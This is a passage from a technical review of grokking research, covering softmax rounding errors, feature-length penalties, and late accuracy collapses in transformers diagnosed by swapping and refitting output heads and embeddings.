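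Barron and colleagues fixed the rounding error by computing the right answer's gradient as the negative of the sum of the other answers' gradients. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, this raised average test accuracy from 94.3 to 100 percent, while StableMax reached 97.3 percent. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, networks with the standard and corrected losses improved together to 61 percent. At around step 1,250, the standard networks hit the float32 limit and fell to 23 percent, while the corrected ones continued to 85 percent.

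*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested the correction on a 28-million-parameter model trained in bfloat16, a less precise number format. The loss spikes came later but still occurred in all five runs.

### Limiting the length of feature vectors

Another way to restrain the logits is to limit the size of the network's internal activity. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, add a penalty to the loss:

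(1/d)(‖h‖ − √d)²,

where h is a vector of d hidden values and ‖h‖ is its length. The penalty is zero when the average squared value is 1.

| Network and task | Comparison | Time to generalize without the penalty | With the penalty | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network, arithmetic modulo 97 | Strong weight decay | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs | 6.3 |
| Transformer, arithmetic modulo 97 | Strong weight decay | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs | 1.5 |
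| Small language model, three-digit addition | No penalty | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps | 2.3 |

At ICML, Tiwari and colleagues reported a speedup of up to sixfold for the multilayer network. The transformer, a small language model, gained much less. They attribute this to its normalization layers, which already limit this growth.

The penalty applies to every hidden layer of the multilayer network and to the output of every attention and hidden layer in the transformer. It therefore changes how the features form but does not directly limit the head's weights, which can still enlarge the logits. The multilayer networks with the penalty developed clear Fourier structure and began to generalize at the same epoch, 2,460. This fits a change in the features better than a late change in the head.

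One comparison in the paper could support the opposite conclusion. Networks with weak weight decay and no penalty reached the same level of Fourier structure at epoch 34,200, but the paper also lists such networks as never generalizing, with a final accuracy of 1.7 percent. If both figures describe the same runs, those networks had periodic structure without correct answers, and refitting their output heads would be worthwhile. The figures may instead come from runs of different lengths.

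### A cause at the output does not imply a hidden solution

A faulty loss calculation can delay generalization even if the features contain no solution. When the error e vanishes, both the head and the features stop improving. Repairing the calculation lets the features learn again. A head refitted just before the repair would still fail, even though the delay would look like a problem with the output layer.

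Logit growth alone also cannot stop a network that has already learned the solution from answering correctly, because enlarging all the logits equally leaves every correct answer correct. Growth can hold back accuracy only by changing what the network learns next. ⊥Grad affects this later learning throughout the network. With a fixed step size, a long weight vector turns less per step than a short one, so preventing unnecessary weight growth can help both the features and the head change direction.

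Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing the network's input rather than its output layer. They represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits instead of a separate input unit, and training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay. Random strings contain no information about a number's size or its position on a circle, so the network must have benefited from something other than ready-made features. Prieto and colleagues attribute the gain to the data being harder to memorize.

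Long delays also occur without rounding error. In float32, the right answer's gradient disappears only when the loss on an example is below about 0.00000006. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's ReLU networks had a training loss near 1.5 during much of the plateau. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss in float64. Nanda and colleagues' transformer still took thousands of steps to generalize after fitting its training pairs.

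One could test whether a stalled network already has a usable solution by refitting its head when test accuracy stops rising. High accuracy after the refit would mean that the original head was failing to use good features, while low accuracy would suggest that the stall had stopped the features from forming.

### A collapse within one update

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* describes networks whose output head failed while their features stayed good. Janati and colleagues' five transformers had generalized on addition modulo 113 by about step 5,500. Between steps 16,056 and 18,069, each network's accuracy fell sharply in a single update, on both training and held-out pairs.

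The hidden layers were trained with Muon, an optimizer whose steps stay almost the same size however small the gradient becomes. The embeddings and the head were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Such collapses don't require Muon, since four of seven AdamW settings that led to grokking also led to a later collapse.

To locate the damage, Janati and colleagues combined the features and heads from just before and just after the update. They also refitted heads on the training pairs shortly after the collapse. The table gives held-out accuracy.

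| Seed | Old features, old head | New features, old head | Old features, new head | New features, new head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.49% | 96.39% | 31.86% | 31.87% | 98.72% |
| 1 | 94.14% | 94.18% | 13.56% | 9.09% | 98.20% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 100.00% | 1.01% | 0.93% | 100.00% |
| 3 | 89.54% | 91.01% | 50.80% | 53.60% | 98.77% |
| 4 | 91.34% | 98.66% | 66.75% | 66.33% | 100.00% |

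The old head did slightly better on the new features than on the old ones in every network, and the new head did badly on both. For seed 0, replacing only the features raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while replacing only the head lowered it by 63.6 points. The joint term was −0.9 points, so the drop came almost entirely from the head.

The old head works on the new features without any alignment, so this result cannot be explained by a gradual change of basis, which can make a checkpoint swap misleading. For seeds 3 and 4, the refits used checkpoints one and four updates after the collapse, when the networks' own accuracy had fallen further, to 32 and 18 percent.

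Freezing parts of the network gave a less clear answer than the swaps did. In an earlier run, Janati and colleagues started from step 44,000, shortly before a collapse, and continued for 2,000 steps. Freezing either the unembedding or the hidden layers prevented the collapse, so it needed both parts to keep changing. Only the swaps showed which part broke the predictions at the final step.

### Splitting the change in the logits

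Let W₀ be the old head, W₁ = W₀ + ΔW the new one, and h₁ the new features of some input. The logits after the update are

W₁h₁ = W₀h₁ + ΔW h₁.

The first term gives the accurate predictions of the old head on the new features, so the harm must come from ΔW h₁. Now let μ be the average of h₁ over the training pairs. Writing h₁ as μ plus its difference from μ gives

ΔW h₁ = ΔWμ + ΔW(h₁ − μ).

The mean term ΔWμ raises or lowers each answer's score by an amount that is the same for every input, while the centred term ΔW(h₁ − μ) depends on the input.

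The average feature vector, μ, had grown to a length between 10,374 and 12,203. At a length of 11,000, moving one row of the head by 0.001 in the direction of μ changes the logit of that row's answer by 11 on every input. Janati and colleagues added each term separately to the old head's logits and measured held-out accuracy.

| Seed | Old head | Plus centred term only | Plus mean term only | Plus both |
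|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.39% | 95.26% | 32.11% | 31.87% |
| 1 | 94.18% | 92.48% | 9.42% | 9.09% |
| 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| 3 | 91.01% | 87.20% | 53.34% | 53.60% |
| 4 | 98.66% | 98.46% | 66.07% | 66.33% |

The mean term alone reproduces the full loss of accuracy to within 0.33 percentage points. This result does not depend on the basis, because applying the same change of basis to both checkpoints leaves ΔWμ unchanged.

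The features still contributed to the collapse. The mean term is a product, so if the average feature vector had been a hundred times shorter, the same change in the head would have had a hundredth of the effect. The swaps show that the head's update was the immediate cause, but they don't explain why the features had grown so large or why the update was so harmful.

### How rounding errors can build up

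Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, explain how rounding errors can enlarge the features. For one training example, the gradient for row c of the head is e_c φ(x). Added over all rows, this gives

(Σ_c e_c) φ(x).

In exact arithmetic, the entries of e sum to zero, so the average row of the head does not change. When the right answer's entry rounds to zero, the sum becomes positive, and training moves the average row in the direction opposite to the average feature vector. The gradient to the features, Wᵀe, depends on this row, so training also pushes the features further in the direction opposite to the row. The average row and the average feature vector therefore make each other grow, and under Liu and colleagues' assumptions the growth eventually becomes exponential.

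Moving every row of the output layer by the same amount would not change any prediction. But Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which differs between rows, so a common error moves some answers' rows more than others. When Janati and colleagues passed a common error through optimizer states saved at step 15,000, 46 to 73 percent of the resulting update, measured by its length, differed between answers. With plain gradient descent, that share was essentially zero.

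They then continued training the five networks with several changes.

| Change | Steps | Networks that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to the first collapse | 5 of 5 |
| Accurate calculation of the loss and its derivative | 6,000–100,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Gradient corrected only so that it adds up to zero | 15,000–20,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Hidden layers' learning rate cut to a tenth | 6,000–100,000 | 5 of 5 |
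| Accurate gradient at the failing update only | One update | 5 of 5 |

With the accurate calculation, measured held-out accuracy never fell below 98.86 percent, and all five networks finished at 100 percent. The zero-sum correction is the best evidence for Liu and colleagues' explanation because it prevented the collapse even though it left an error of 53 to 86 percent in the derivative. The nonzero sum therefore mattered more than the derivative's overall accuracy.

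Correcting the last gradient came too late because Adam's stored averages already reflected the earlier errors. The failing updates pointed in a useful direction but went much too far, and taking 1 percent of the step lowered the training loss. In two of the networks, Janati and colleagues repaired the failure and resumed training, but whenever a successful repair kept Adam's stored averages, the network failed again at the next update.

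The same rounding error can also help a network generalize. Liu and colleagues trained networks on modular division without weight decay, and each spike in the training loss came with a rise in test accuracy, which reached 100 percent after 500,000 steps. Computing only the loss in float64 removed the spikes. Liu and colleagues suggest that a spike may move a stuck network to a region where it can learn again. But in Barron and colleagues' networks, which used weight decay, the spikes only slowed and impaired generalization.

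### With normalization, the failure moves to the embeddings

Janati and colleagues also trained four transformers with a normalization layer before the attention, the hidden neurons and the output head, so the features could not grow to a length of 10,000. All four used the accurate loss calculation from the start, but they still grokked and then collapsed, between steps 14,271 and 15,789. An earlier trial run had also grokked and then collapsed, at step 28,495.

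In these networks, installing only the new embeddings caused the collapse, while exchanging the head changed held-out accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. With the old embeddings in place, accuracy was at least 97.87 percent for any combination of old and new hidden layers and heads. The cause of these failures is unknown, but it cannot be rounding in the loss, because the relative error in the derivative before the update was below 0.00001 percent.

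Newly fitted heads also scored lower after the update. Their accuracy was 98 to 100 percent in all four networks just before it and 17, 65, 94 and 3 percent just after. In most of these networks, the update made the answers much harder to read from the features.

The network with the 94 percent score had fallen to 63 percent accuracy on its own because of new embeddings, yet a new head could still recover most of the answers. Only the swap showed that the embeddings were the cause. A successful refit shows that the features are usable, but it does not show that the head was the part that changed.

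### A positive control for the plateau

The transformers without normalization are a positive control for the late-readout explanation, meaning a case where the test should find an effect because independent evidence shows it is there. The swaps show that these networks' features still supported the right answers while their own heads failed, and the refits found working heads, as expected. The table compares these networks with the normalized transformers and with the same unnormalized networks just after memorization.

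| State of the network | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Refitted head, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head failure after grokking | 1–48% | 1–32% | 98–100% |
| Embedding failure after grokking | 1–64% | 1–63% | 3–94% |
| Just after memorization | About 100% | 0.1–1% | 0.02–1.1% |

Janati and colleagues used the same fitting procedure in all three states. After the head failure, it recovered a solution from 128 features even though the network's own head gave mostly wrong answers. The failed refits after memorization are therefore better evidence that the features were not ready, since a general weakness in the procedure would also have spoiled the refits after the head failure.

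The control is an imperfect match for the plateau. The collapsed networks had trained for thousands of steps after they generalized, so their features probably contained a much clearer solution than any in a memorizing network's features. Refits that succeed on the collapsed networks may therefore still miss a fainter solution during the plateau. One could test this by weakening the solution in a generalized network's features by known amounts and seeing when the refits begin to fail.

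Another difference is that the failed heads got both the training pairs and the held-out pairs wrong, whereas a head on the plateau gets only the held-out pairs wrong. A fixed bonus for some answers, as in the mean term, would normally lower accuracy on both kinds of pair.

### Late loss of generalization with perfect training accuracy

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) describe a late failure that looks more like the original plateau. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps, with large initial weights and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked around step 1 million and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this anti-grokking and also report it in a transformer trained on modular addition. The 50 percent accuracy is well above the 10 percent expected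 from guessing among ten digits, although they describe the fall as a return to chance.

Softmax collapse cannot explain the result on digits because the network used squared error, which involves no softmax, and trained in float64. Prakash and Martin found "correlation traps" in the hidden layers. To detect them, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compare the shuffled matrix's spectrum with that of a random matrix. A trap is an unusually large value in the shuffled matrix's spectrum, and it indicates that the entries themselves have an unusual distribution, such as a large average. The first hidden layer had no traps at peak accuracy and an average of 7.5 after the decline. With weight decay there were fewer traps, and accuracy fell much less.

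The traps are in layers that compute the features, so it is plausible that the features were damaged. But the traps appearing around the same time as the decline does not establish that they caused it, and the output head may also have changed. Refitting heads before and after the decline, and swapping the old and new heads, would show whether the network had lost a usable solution or still had one but no longer used it.
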